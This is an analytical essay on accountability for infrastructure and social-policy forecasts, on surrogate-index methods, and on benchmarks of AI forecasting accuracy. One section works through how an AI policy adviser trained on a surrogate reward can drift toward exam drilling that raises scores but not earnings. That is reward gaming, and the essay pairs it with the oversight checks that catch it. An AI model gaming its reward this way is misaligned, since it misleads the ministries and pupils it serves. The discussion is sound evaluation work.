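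Forecasters can also leave the business. InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reported that AECOM had decided to stop forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. In ENR's *Suit over failed Brisbane P3 focuses on traffic projections*, an industry publisher says such settlements led some firms to change their methods and others to give up this work. Neither article shows that forecasts became more accurate. The ENR article also quotes a traffic consultant who was amazed that investors do not insist on an independent evaluation of existing forecasts, which would cost far less than a lawsuit and take place before investors spend their money.

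Litigation is better at uncovering how a forecast went wrong. Without the suits, outsiders might never have learned of AECOM's emails. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit* reports that in the Airport Link case, Arup's former lead forecaster agreed under cross-examination that his model had treated the tolled route as cheaper because drivers paid electronically, and that this was "totally and utterly absurd". Comparing the forecast with the traffic could not have revealed that mistake. But evidence disappears over time. By 2012, some of the Clem7 traffic models no longer existed, AECOM's barrister told the court.

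### Who would be liable for AI advice

Australian law can hold a company liable for a misleading statement that it allowed to appear in a prospectus. If AECOM had produced its forecast with an AI model and put its own name to the result, it would presumably have faced the same suit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned a few hundred dollars and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a business cannot avoid responsibility for advice to its customers by blaming the software.

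The developer's position is much less certain. It may not know the tunnel exists, and its terms of use may tell customers not to rely on the model's forecasts. But a ministry that consults the model directly, without an engineering firm, may have nobody else to sue. The Clem7 trial might have shown how a court divides responsibility among a forecaster, a client who pushes for certain assumptions and a supplier of faulty inputs, but the case settled before the court decided. Such rulings are rare. According to Maurice Blackburn's *CALA Jul 2026 Report* (2026), no shareholder class action in Australia had succeeded at trial until April 2026.

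A ministry that sued would probably also have to show that the advice had influenced its decision. The Clem7 judge thought many of the investors might never have read the traffic forecasts. A dated file showing what the minister read would help the ministry's case.

A preserved AI model could provide evidence that no human forecaster can. If the consortium had told an AI adviser to favour high revenue, an expert witness could rerun the same model without that instruction and measure how far the forecast fell. This would be possible only if the developer had kept the model, so a ministry's contract should require the developer to keep it for at least as long as the ministry might need to sue.

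## Predicting the long-run effects of social policies from early results

The traffic forecast for Clem7 and the P80 budget for a railway both describe what will happen, but a minister choosing a social programme needs to know what the programme will change. Suppose an AI adviser correctly forecasts that 46 per cent of the people who take a job-training course will be in work ten years later. If 45 per cent would have been in work anyway, the course raised employment among them by only one percentage point. In a funding proposal (Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*), the economist David Rhys Bernard calls predictions of what will happen "state" forecasts and predictions of what a policy will change "impact" forecasts. He points out that most forecasting research, such as the work on world politics, is about state forecasts.

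A ministry cannot learn what would have happened without a particular railway, but researchers can test a social programme in a randomised trial, offering it to people chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. Measuring the programme's effect on employment after ten years still takes ten years, so researchers who want an answer sooner have to predict it from the early results.

### The surrogate index

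Medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. *Identification and estimation of treatment effects on long-term outcomes in clinical trials* (2022) describes a trial on IgA nephropathy, a chronic kidney disease, that used the change in urine protein over six months as a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

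Their method needs two datasets. The first is the trial, which records who received the programme and everyone's early measurements. The second is an older dataset on other people, with the same early measurements and also the late outcome. Researchers use the older dataset to work out what late outcome to expect from each combination of early measurements. They then apply that prediction to everyone in the trial. In symbols, if S stands for the early measurements and Y for the late outcome, the surrogate index is

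h(s) = E[Y | S = s],

and the estimated long-run effect is the average of h(S) in the programme group minus its average in the comparison group. If h is linear, researchers can multiply the programme's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's coefficient in the older data, and add up the results.

Suppose a ministry tries out tutoring for 12-year-olds and wants to know how it will affect their annual earnings at 30. In the older data, each extra point on a maths test goes with £100 more in earnings, and each extra day of school attended goes with £20 more. After two years, the tutored pupils score 5 points higher and attend 10 more days than the others. The estimated effect is 5 × 100 + 10 × 20 = £700 a year.

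That figure is right only under three assumptions. The first is that the two groups were alike to begin with, which is why pupils are assigned by lot. The second, called surrogacy, is that tutoring affects earnings only through the measured scores and attendance, so once a researcher knows these for a pupil, knowing whether the pupil had a tutor should not improve the prediction of earnings. The third, comparability, is that these pupils will earn the same on average as pupils in the older data with the same scores and attendance.

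| What is really going on | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | £700 | £700 |
| Tutoring also builds confidence worth £300, which nobody measured | £700 | £1,000 |
| Employers now pay only £50 for each maths point | £700 | £450 |
| £40 of the £100 per point comes from family wealth, which raises both scores and earnings | £700 | £500 |
| Tutors raised scores by drilling pupils on old exam papers, which is worth nothing at work | £700 | £200 |
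| The drilling also replaced practical courses worth £400 | £700 | −£200 |

Statisticians call the last case the surrogate paradox. The programme improves an early measurement that is normally good for the outcome, but makes the outcome worse. The problem in the family-wealth case is harder to see, because the tutoring does work entirely through scores and attendance. But the older data make a maths point look more valuable than it is. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates.

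After two years the ministry would see the same data in all six cases. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications, because neither dataset records both the programme and the late outcome for the same person. An AI adviser could therefore estimate £700 without any error of arithmetic or reasoning and still get the sign of the effect wrong.

The method also suits one-off policies better than continuing ones. A one-off grant can plausibly produce all its long-run effects through changes that researchers observe in the first few years. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran et al., 2024) argues that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for a benefit that continues for ten years, because the benefit keeps affecting people after the early measurements. Many of the policies on which ministers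 want advice are meant to be permanent, so they have the same problem.

### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, evaluators had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had quarterly records on both groups for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

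Athey and colleagues then set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them. They used data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to nine-year employment, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
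| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the effect was large at first but then faded. After six quarters, a supervisor who assumed the early effect would last would have forecast 11.7 points, almost double the actual effect. The surrogate index gave 6.1. At the other sites, having a job early on only partly predicted having one later, so the index discounted the early gain.

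The test was easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the researchers had already seen. Those quarters account for 11.7 × 6/36 ≈ 2.0 of the 6.4 points. But the index also did well on the other 30 quarters. Its estimate implies an average effect of about 5.0 points for that period, close to the actual average of about 5.3.

A bigger difficulty is that we know only in hindsight that six quarters of data were enough. After three quarters the estimate was 4.2 points, and nobody at the time could have known whether to trust it or wait. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-run results for each kind of programme, and their own study provides one entry. A ministry could then use six quarters of data on a new training course because six quarters had been enough for earlier ones.

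The full Riverside data also made it possible to check the assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, when knowing who had been in the programme changed predicted employment by only 0.4 points. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside ended up with employment about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to put down to chance. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for the programme and control groups cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. It would have been wrong if early jobs had led to lasting work much more often in Riverside than elsewhere.

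Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they could not have shown whether the programme helped.

### Nine trials with known long-run results

One success in one state is weak evidence. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method on nine randomised trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. Researchers had followed participants for 5 to 20 years, but for ten years or more in only three trials. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues calculated the real long-term effect, then hid the later outcomes and tried to predict that effect from earlier surveys. To compare effects on different outcomes, such as income and years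 of schooling, they divided each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome.

The real effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations and the surrogate estimates were about 0.05 lower, so the estimates missed about half of the benefit. If annual incomes in a district had a standard deviation of £1,000, a programme that raised them by £105 would typically appear to raise them by £55.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but their own results show that this is risky for any single policy. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cases, so if they are roughly normal, about 29 per cent of the estimates are too high. The estimates were also generally pulled towards zero, rising on average by only 0.3 for each 1.0 of real effect. For a harmful policy, this makes the harm look smaller, so the estimate is too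 favourable.

The most likely cause is missing pathways. Deworming might raise adult incomes both through schooling, which the surveys measured, and through social skills, which they may have missed. If both help, an estimate based on schooling alone is too low. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, whose forecasts for individuals clustered around the average. This explanation is weaker because forecasts of one person's income should stay near the average if early surveys explain little of it, and those individual errors cancel across a group as long as the assumptions hold. Ordinary linear regression, which isn't designed to shrink its estimates, was also about as biased as the other models.

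The choice of statistical method made little difference.

| Prediction method | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| The single best surrogate | −0.059 | 0.110 |
| Linear regression on all surrogates | −0.049 | 0.105 |
| M-lasso, which picks surrogates linked to the programme or the outcome | −0.050 | 0.102 |
| Boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method | −0.057 | 0.115 |
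| M-lasso with participants' background characteristics added | −0.064 | 0.127 |

Adding background characteristics such as household wealth made the estimates slightly worse, although it should have improved them, as it would in the tutoring example. Bernard and colleagues think that leaving wealth out pushed the estimates up, which offset part of the downward error from missing pathways. They sensibly advise against relying on the two errors to cancel.

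Their most useful finding for anyone auditing an AI adviser is that better predictions of the late outcome did not produce better estimates of the effect. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 and had no clear relation to the size of the error in the estimated effect. A model could accurately predict which children will be rich at 30, mostly from their parents' income, and still be useless for estimating the effect of deworming. An adviser's good record on state forecasts is therefore weak evidence that its impact forecasts are accurate.

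Other choices may matter more, but nine trials are too few to tell. Simple programmes, such as a cash grant, had an average absolute error of 0.059, against 0.107 for complex ones, such as a package of training and support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each extra year between the last early survey and the outcome added between 0.006 and 0.009 to the absolute error, which was not significant either. Over ten years, that would add up to between 0.06 and 0.09, which is most of the average real effect. With so few trials, the lack of a statistically significant decline in accuracy doesn't show that there is none.

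The test was also favourable to the method in two ways. First, Bernard and colleagues trained their prediction models on each trial's own comparison group, which largely removes the comparability problem, whereas a ministry would usually have to use older data from somewhere else. Second, researchers tend to pay for a long follow-up when the early results look promising, so programmes with weak early effects are probably under-represented.

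The method is biased, but its estimates are more precise because they exclude variation in long-run results that is unrelated to the early measurements. Their standard errors were on average 52 per cent as large as those of the real long-run results. Given this ratio and the typical error of 0.102, a surrogate estimate is more accurate than the trial's own final result when the trial's standard error exceeds 0.102/√(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 0.12. A trial with about 280 participants, half of them in the programme, has a standard error of that size. If the method's errors are like those in the nine trials, the surrogate estimate could therefore be the better guide for a small pilot scheme, even once the ten-year results are available.

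### Asking people instead

A forecaster can also read the early results and judge what will happen next. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 participants about seven randomised trials that had measured effects over at least five years. They wanted to compare academics, experienced forecasters and lay people.

The design avoids most of the wait for long-run results. According to Manifund, only early results from each trial were public, typically from its second year, and the researchers running the trials were about to finish measuring the effects after five to ten years. A participant could use two-year results to forecast a ten-year effect, and Bernard could grade that eight-year forecast within months.

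Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than lay people. On the main measure, a log score, the experienced forecasters beat the academics. A log score depends on how much probability a person gave to the result that occurred. Suppose two people both give 0.05 as their best guess, but one is nearly certain that the effect lies between 0.04 and 0.06 while the other allows for anything from −0.10 to 0.20. If the real effect is 0.12, their best guesses are equally wrong, but the first person has a much worse log score. When Bernard compared only the best guesses, academics and experienced forecasters did about equally well. The experienced forecasters did better on the log score because they were better at judging how wide a range to give, although all three groups gave ranges that were too narrow.

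Neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, but giving people advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the local area had no detectable benefit. Bernard and Schoenegger conclude that long-run forecasting is extremely difficult. Bernard had also hoped to learn how quickly accuracy falls as the time horizon lengthens, but seven trials are a small sample for answering that, however many forecasts people make about them.

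The small number of experienced forecasters also weakens the comparison between groups. Bernard had budgeted $3,000 to pay 30 of them for two hours each, but he recruited fewer and spent $1,100, enough for 11 people at the planned rate. He had estimated a 75 per cent chance of recruiting all 30 if he got the money, and later said he had been significantly overconfident.

Human forecasters seem to err in the opposite direction from the surrogate index. DellaVigna and Vivalt, in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results, and found that people overestimated effects on average. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were somewhat more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help.

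AI models can now make impact forecasts of this kind. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models researchers' registered plans for studies, most of them randomised trials. She then compared the models' forecasts with results published after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models' 80 per cent ranges contained about the right share of results, unlike the ranges given by people in Bernard and Schoenegger's experiment.

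Vivalt's result shows that AI models can forecast a policy's effects, not just future conditions. It doesn't show that they can do so ten years ahead, because the questions were about effects at whatever date each study had measured them. A supervisor could test ten-year forecasts by repeating Bernard and Schoenegger's design with an AI adviser. The supervisor would give the adviser the two-year results of a trial whose ten-year results exist but are unpublished, then grade its forecast as soon as the ten-year results came out. Each trial can be used this way only once, because later models may have been trained on the published results.

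### When the early measurement becomes the target

A developer who cannot wait ten years for an outcome might base an AI adviser's reward on a surrogate estimate. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes how technology companies already do something similar, judging a product change on a single criterion, often built from surrogates, after an experiment that may last only seven days. For an adviser on social policy, the reward could be the predicted effect of each programme it recommends on earnings at age 30, calculated from test scores and attendance after two years.

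Such a reward is tied to measured results, which is an advantage over rewarding whatever advice people approve of. A well-built index can also be a better target than a crude early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) looked for the policy that would bring in the most revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen with a surrogate index improved on existing practice, but one chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement.

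Training the AI adviser changes which policies the index is used to evaluate. The older data show how scores relate to earnings among pupils whose schools were not trying to exploit that relation. An adviser rewarded for high scores will search for the policies that raise scores most, whether or not they also raise earnings.

Suppose the adviser is designing a tutoring programme of five hours a week. Each hour of real teaching raises a pupil's maths score by 1 point and later earnings by £100, while each hour of drilling on old exam papers raises the score by 2 points but has no effect on earnings. Nobody in the older data was drilled, so the index's estimate of £100 per point is correct for those pupils.

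| Programme | Score gain | Reward | True effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours of teaching | 5 points | £500 | £500 |
| Three hours of teaching, two of drilling | 7 points | £700 | £300 |
| Five hours of drilling | 10 points | £1,000 | £0 |

Every step from teaching to drilling raises the reward and lowers the benefit, so training would push the adviser to the last row. For this to happen, the adviser only has to recommend the programmes that earned high rewards. It needn't intend to deceive anyone, or even represent drilling as different from teaching.

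Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks stop predicting sales. Athey and colleagues propose using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, or several different tests.

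In the tutoring example, suppose the ministry adds a second maths test in an unfamiliar format. Teaching raises both scores equally, but drilling raises only the first. If the index values a point on each test at £50, five hours of teaching add five points to each score, worth 5 × 50 + 5 × 50 = £500, and five hours of drilling add ten points to the first, worth 10 × 50 = £500. The adviser then does equally well by recommending either. With a third test that drilling cannot raise, and a value of £33.33 per point on each, teaching is still worth £500 but drilling only £333. The extra tests help only until the adviser finds a way to drill pupils for them too, which is more likely if a developer publishes the index or trains on it for long enough.

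Even without such exploitation, the winner's curse inflates the estimates for the policies an adviser chooses. Suppose an adviser compares ten equally good policies with uncorrelated surrogate errors that resemble those in the nine trials, averaging −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The policy with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. As with the ten traffic forecasts, that error is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or −0.05 + 1.54 × 0.09 ≈ +0.09. The estimate for the chosen policy is then too high by almost as much as the average real effect in those trials, even though the method underestimates the typical policy.

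A developer can reduce both problems by keeping some early measurements out of the reward. If the adviser trains on maths scores and attendance, the supervisor can check its recommended programmes against teachers' reports or a test that the developer never used. The supervisor should be suspicious of programmes that raise only the rewarded measures. Athey and colleagues suggest a related check, in which researchers predict intermediate measurements from the earliest ones and then see whether the predictions hold. The ministry could predict attainment at 16 from results at 14. If drilled pupils had fallen back by 16, it would find out long before they reached 30.

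The supervisor should also test the adviser on a mix of finished trials, some in which a large early gain faded and others in which it lasted. Given the first six quarters of data from Riverside, an adviser that had learned to value early employment for its own sake would forecast a gain of about 11.7 points, while one that had learned what early employment leads to would forecast about 6.4. Because the Riverside figures are published, a fair test needs trials whose late results the model has not seen.

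Finally, the ministry should keep following a random sample of the programmes it adopts on the adviser's recommendation, with a comparison group for each, until the late outcomes are known. The results will come too late to correct the model that gave the advice, but they would show whether the index still predicts long-run effects when an AI adviser has chosen the policies. Older data cannot show this, and the developer of the next adviser would need to know it before using the same reward.

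## Do short-range forecasting records carry over to ten years?

A ministry can grade an AI adviser's forecasts of next month's events within weeks, and the best AI systems now do about as well on such questions as the best human forecasters. A good short-range record would be a reason to trust a forecast about the northern railway if forecasters who are accurate a few months ahead also tend to be accurate ten years ahead. Testing this requires collecting precise long-range forecasts and waiting for the outcomes.

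### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to testing this. He asked 13 people in 1988 and a group of 34 in 1997 how likely certain countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and to prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether secession, war or negotiation would change certain borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022.

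Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. He left out countries such as Iceland, whose nuclear future was too easy to guess. The forecasters picked probabilities in steps of 0.1, at about one country a minute, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Fifteen forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because of their careers or publications, and nine as specialists on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

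| Subject and horizon | Share of cases that changed | Brier score of a base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
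| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the forecast is a demanding standard. The nuclear specialists beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave the countries that went nuclear an average probability of 72 per cent and the others 9 per cent, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else.

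Brier scores rise with the horizon partly because more events have had time to happen, so dividing the forecasters' score by the base-rate score gives a fairer measure of how fast accuracy falls. For the nuclear specialists, that ratio was about a third at ten years and about half at 25 years. On borders, it was about two-thirds at five and ten years but nearly nine-tenths at 25, when the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than predictions based on how often borders change.

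The nuclear result depends on only three events, the weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues' significance tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, even though a weapons test within five years also counts as one within 10 and 25 years. A few well-informed hunches about South Asia and North Korea could explain most of the specialists' lead. That would still be expertise, but it is weak evidence about long-range forecasting in general. Tetlock and colleagues stress that their samples are small and that they deliberately chose favourable questions.

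The study offers some support for judging long-range forecasters by their shorter-range results. On nuclear questions, the specialists were ahead of the generalists at five years and still ahead at 25. On border questions, the two groups were level at both points. But the five-year nuclear scores were a poor test, because only one of the 42 questions had resolved as yes. Someone who had given every question a probability of zero would have matched the specialists at five years, to two decimal places, and beaten the generalists. By 25 years, that person would have scored 0.12, much worse than either group. The five-year scores could therefore have led a supervisor to dismiss generalists who later did much better than this simple rule.

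Even 25 years of results come from a single run of history. The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 11 per cent on average and the generalists at 18 per cent. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the generalists would have scored better if there had been a nuclear war before 2007.

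### Why older forecasts are little help

Before Tetlock's 25-year results were in, a researcher at Open Philanthropy searched for other long-range forecasts to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988, but did not define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One prediction from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but researchers who tried to score it could not find counts for that year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a record of 50 per cent correct could mean good calibration or severe overconfidence. Without a simple baseline forecast for comparison, nobody can tell whether the questions were easy. Often no one had planned to check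 the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

A P80 budget avoids most of these problems, because an auditor can score it and compare it with the promoter's estimate or a reference class.

Tetlock's better-known later tournaments don't show whether short-range accuracy carries over to ten years either. They identified "superforecasters", people who consistently predicted world events better than others, but Open Philanthropy points out that most of those forecasts covered only the next one to six months.

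### ForecastBench and its ten-year questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the questions are about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data.

Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half, the "dataset questions", from public data such as share prices and interest rates. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

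ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, a critique by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the human forecasts used for comparison came from 39 superforecasters who answered once, on 21 July 2024. Those forecasts were less than two and a half years old in early December 2026, and the first ten-year answers are not due until July 2034. A question about whether something will happen by 2034 can close early if it happens, but the questions that close early will all have the answer yes, which makes them a misleading sample.

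The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have not answered any of the same questions, so it adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

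The institute then rescales the scores so that perfect foresight earns 100 and a constant forecast of 50 per cent earns 50, and gives the two kinds of question equal weight. Comparing the rescaled scores across dates can be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which shifted the scale.

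### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, about four months before the institute had projected parity based on earlier progress. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

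The institute tested whether the overall differences could be due to chance. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results proves that the forecasters being compared are equally accurate. The institute also warns that its comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

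The horizon was very short. Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so its forecasts were less than ten weeks old when the institute announced the result.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is fair if the question is whether AI has matched the best that people can do. The objection matters less to a ministry, which is unlikely to have a team of superforecasters to use instead.

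The company's complaint about copying matters more. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus calculated that repeating the displayed price would earn about 70.9 on the institute's scale. In August 2026, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6, so both did better than that, but by much less than their full scores suggest.

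Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and a little more accurate than the one displayed. There is some evidence that AI systems can add information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the market on a set of harder questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave more accurate results than the market alone.

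Nobody runs a prediction market on what the northern line will cost, so an AI forecasting that cost has no market price to draw on. Results from the institute's baseline models, which lack the search tools of the leading systems, suggest how much this can matter. On market questions, the models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 per cent.

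### Contests with fresh human forecasts

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. For now, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a better comparison. It gives AI bots and ten of its own professional forecasters the same new questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots.

Metaculus averages the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the average with the professionals' combined forecasts. A negative score means the professionals forecast better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a further rise to −0.26, which is not significantly different from zero. Individual professionals still have an edge.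 Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

These results weaken Good Judgment's case. In July 2026 it said Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but that was no longer true of the spring round. Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best forecasters, but a year later he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

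Earlier claims that AI matched human forecasters were less convincing. According to the overview *AI forecasting in 2026*, one team's model beat a human crowd on past questions only after the researchers recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's. The model may also have had access to information from after the forecast dates.

The Metaculus questions covered topics such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries, and the spring ones all resolved between January and May. The results are strong evidence that AI systems are close to the best human forecasters a few months ahead, but they provide no information about how accurately AI systems forecast ten years ahead.

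### Training on last month's news

Developers also use short-range questions for training. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write three questions from each of about 248,000 newspaper articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. The answers were taken from the same articles. In one example, the forecaster has to name who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

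A different model then discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer and kept the best remaining one from each article. More than 40 per cent of those contained their own answer, so the model rewrote or discarded them. Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions with numerical answers. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 remained. Training on questions that gave away their answers made the forecaster worse.

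The forecaster gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

As with the Brier score, the forecaster gets the highest expected reward by giving an honest probability. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated probability is q, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. The extra 1 for a right answer does not change that, but it encourages the forecaster to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.11 with the extra 1 and only 0.01 without it, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence gets 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" to about 40 per cent of questions without the extra 1 and about 4 per cent with it.

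The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has eight billion parameters. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Training improved both its accuracy and its calibration. Its calibration also improved on exam questions in science and other subjects, so at least some of what it learned about stating uncertainty carried over to different material.

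That is encouraging, but a ten-year forecast involves a different kind of uncertainty. A model forecasting a railway's results has to estimate how much could still happen, rather than whether it has the right answer to a question that is already settled, as on an exam.

Chandak and colleagues included one long-range test, with questions about events up to 2028. Since most of the answers were not yet known, they measured whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Giving a railway line a higher chance of opening by 2027 than by 2028, for example, is inconsistent. A trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against such probabilities. After training, a measure based on that profit improved by 44 per cent, and a second measure of consistency improved by 19 per cent. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, as they might be if an adviser gave every railway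 a 95 per cent chance of staying within budget even though many went over.

The training covered a much shorter range. Chandak and colleagues let the forecaster read articles published up to one month before the answer was due, and in their tests such articles raised the accuracy of various models by 9 to 18 percentage points. They had also removed numerical answers, so the news questions gave the forecaster no practice at estimating costs.

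### From months to a decade

A short-range record justifies trust in a ten-year forecast only if whatever makes the adviser accurate over a few months keeps working over ten years. Much short-range skill consists of finding the latest news and not expecting too much change. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a question about next month, but over 25 years almost a quarter of the borders Tetlock studied changed. A railway adviser that favours the status quo might stay close to the promoter's current estimate, which is the error that reference class forecasting is designed to correct.

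Short-range tests would also have to be able to detect the kinds of error the adviser makes at long range. Suppose construction prices rise one percentage point a year faster than an adviser expects, and also vary unpredictably from month to month with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. In a one-month forecast, the adviser's mistake is only about 0.083 per cent, tiny compared with the random variation. Over 120 months, the mistake accumulates to about 10 per cent, while the random changes partly cancel, giving a standard deviation of √120 ≈ 11 per cent.

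With the same error rates as in the earlier test of P80 budgets, a supervisor who wanted to catch this mistake from one-month forecasts would need

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / 0.0833]² ≈ 891

independent months, or about 74 years. Data from several countries would shorten the wait, though not in proportion, because construction prices in different countries tend to rise together. Asking about the ten-year trend directly, and comparing the answer with past decades, would be a much quicker way to find the mistake.

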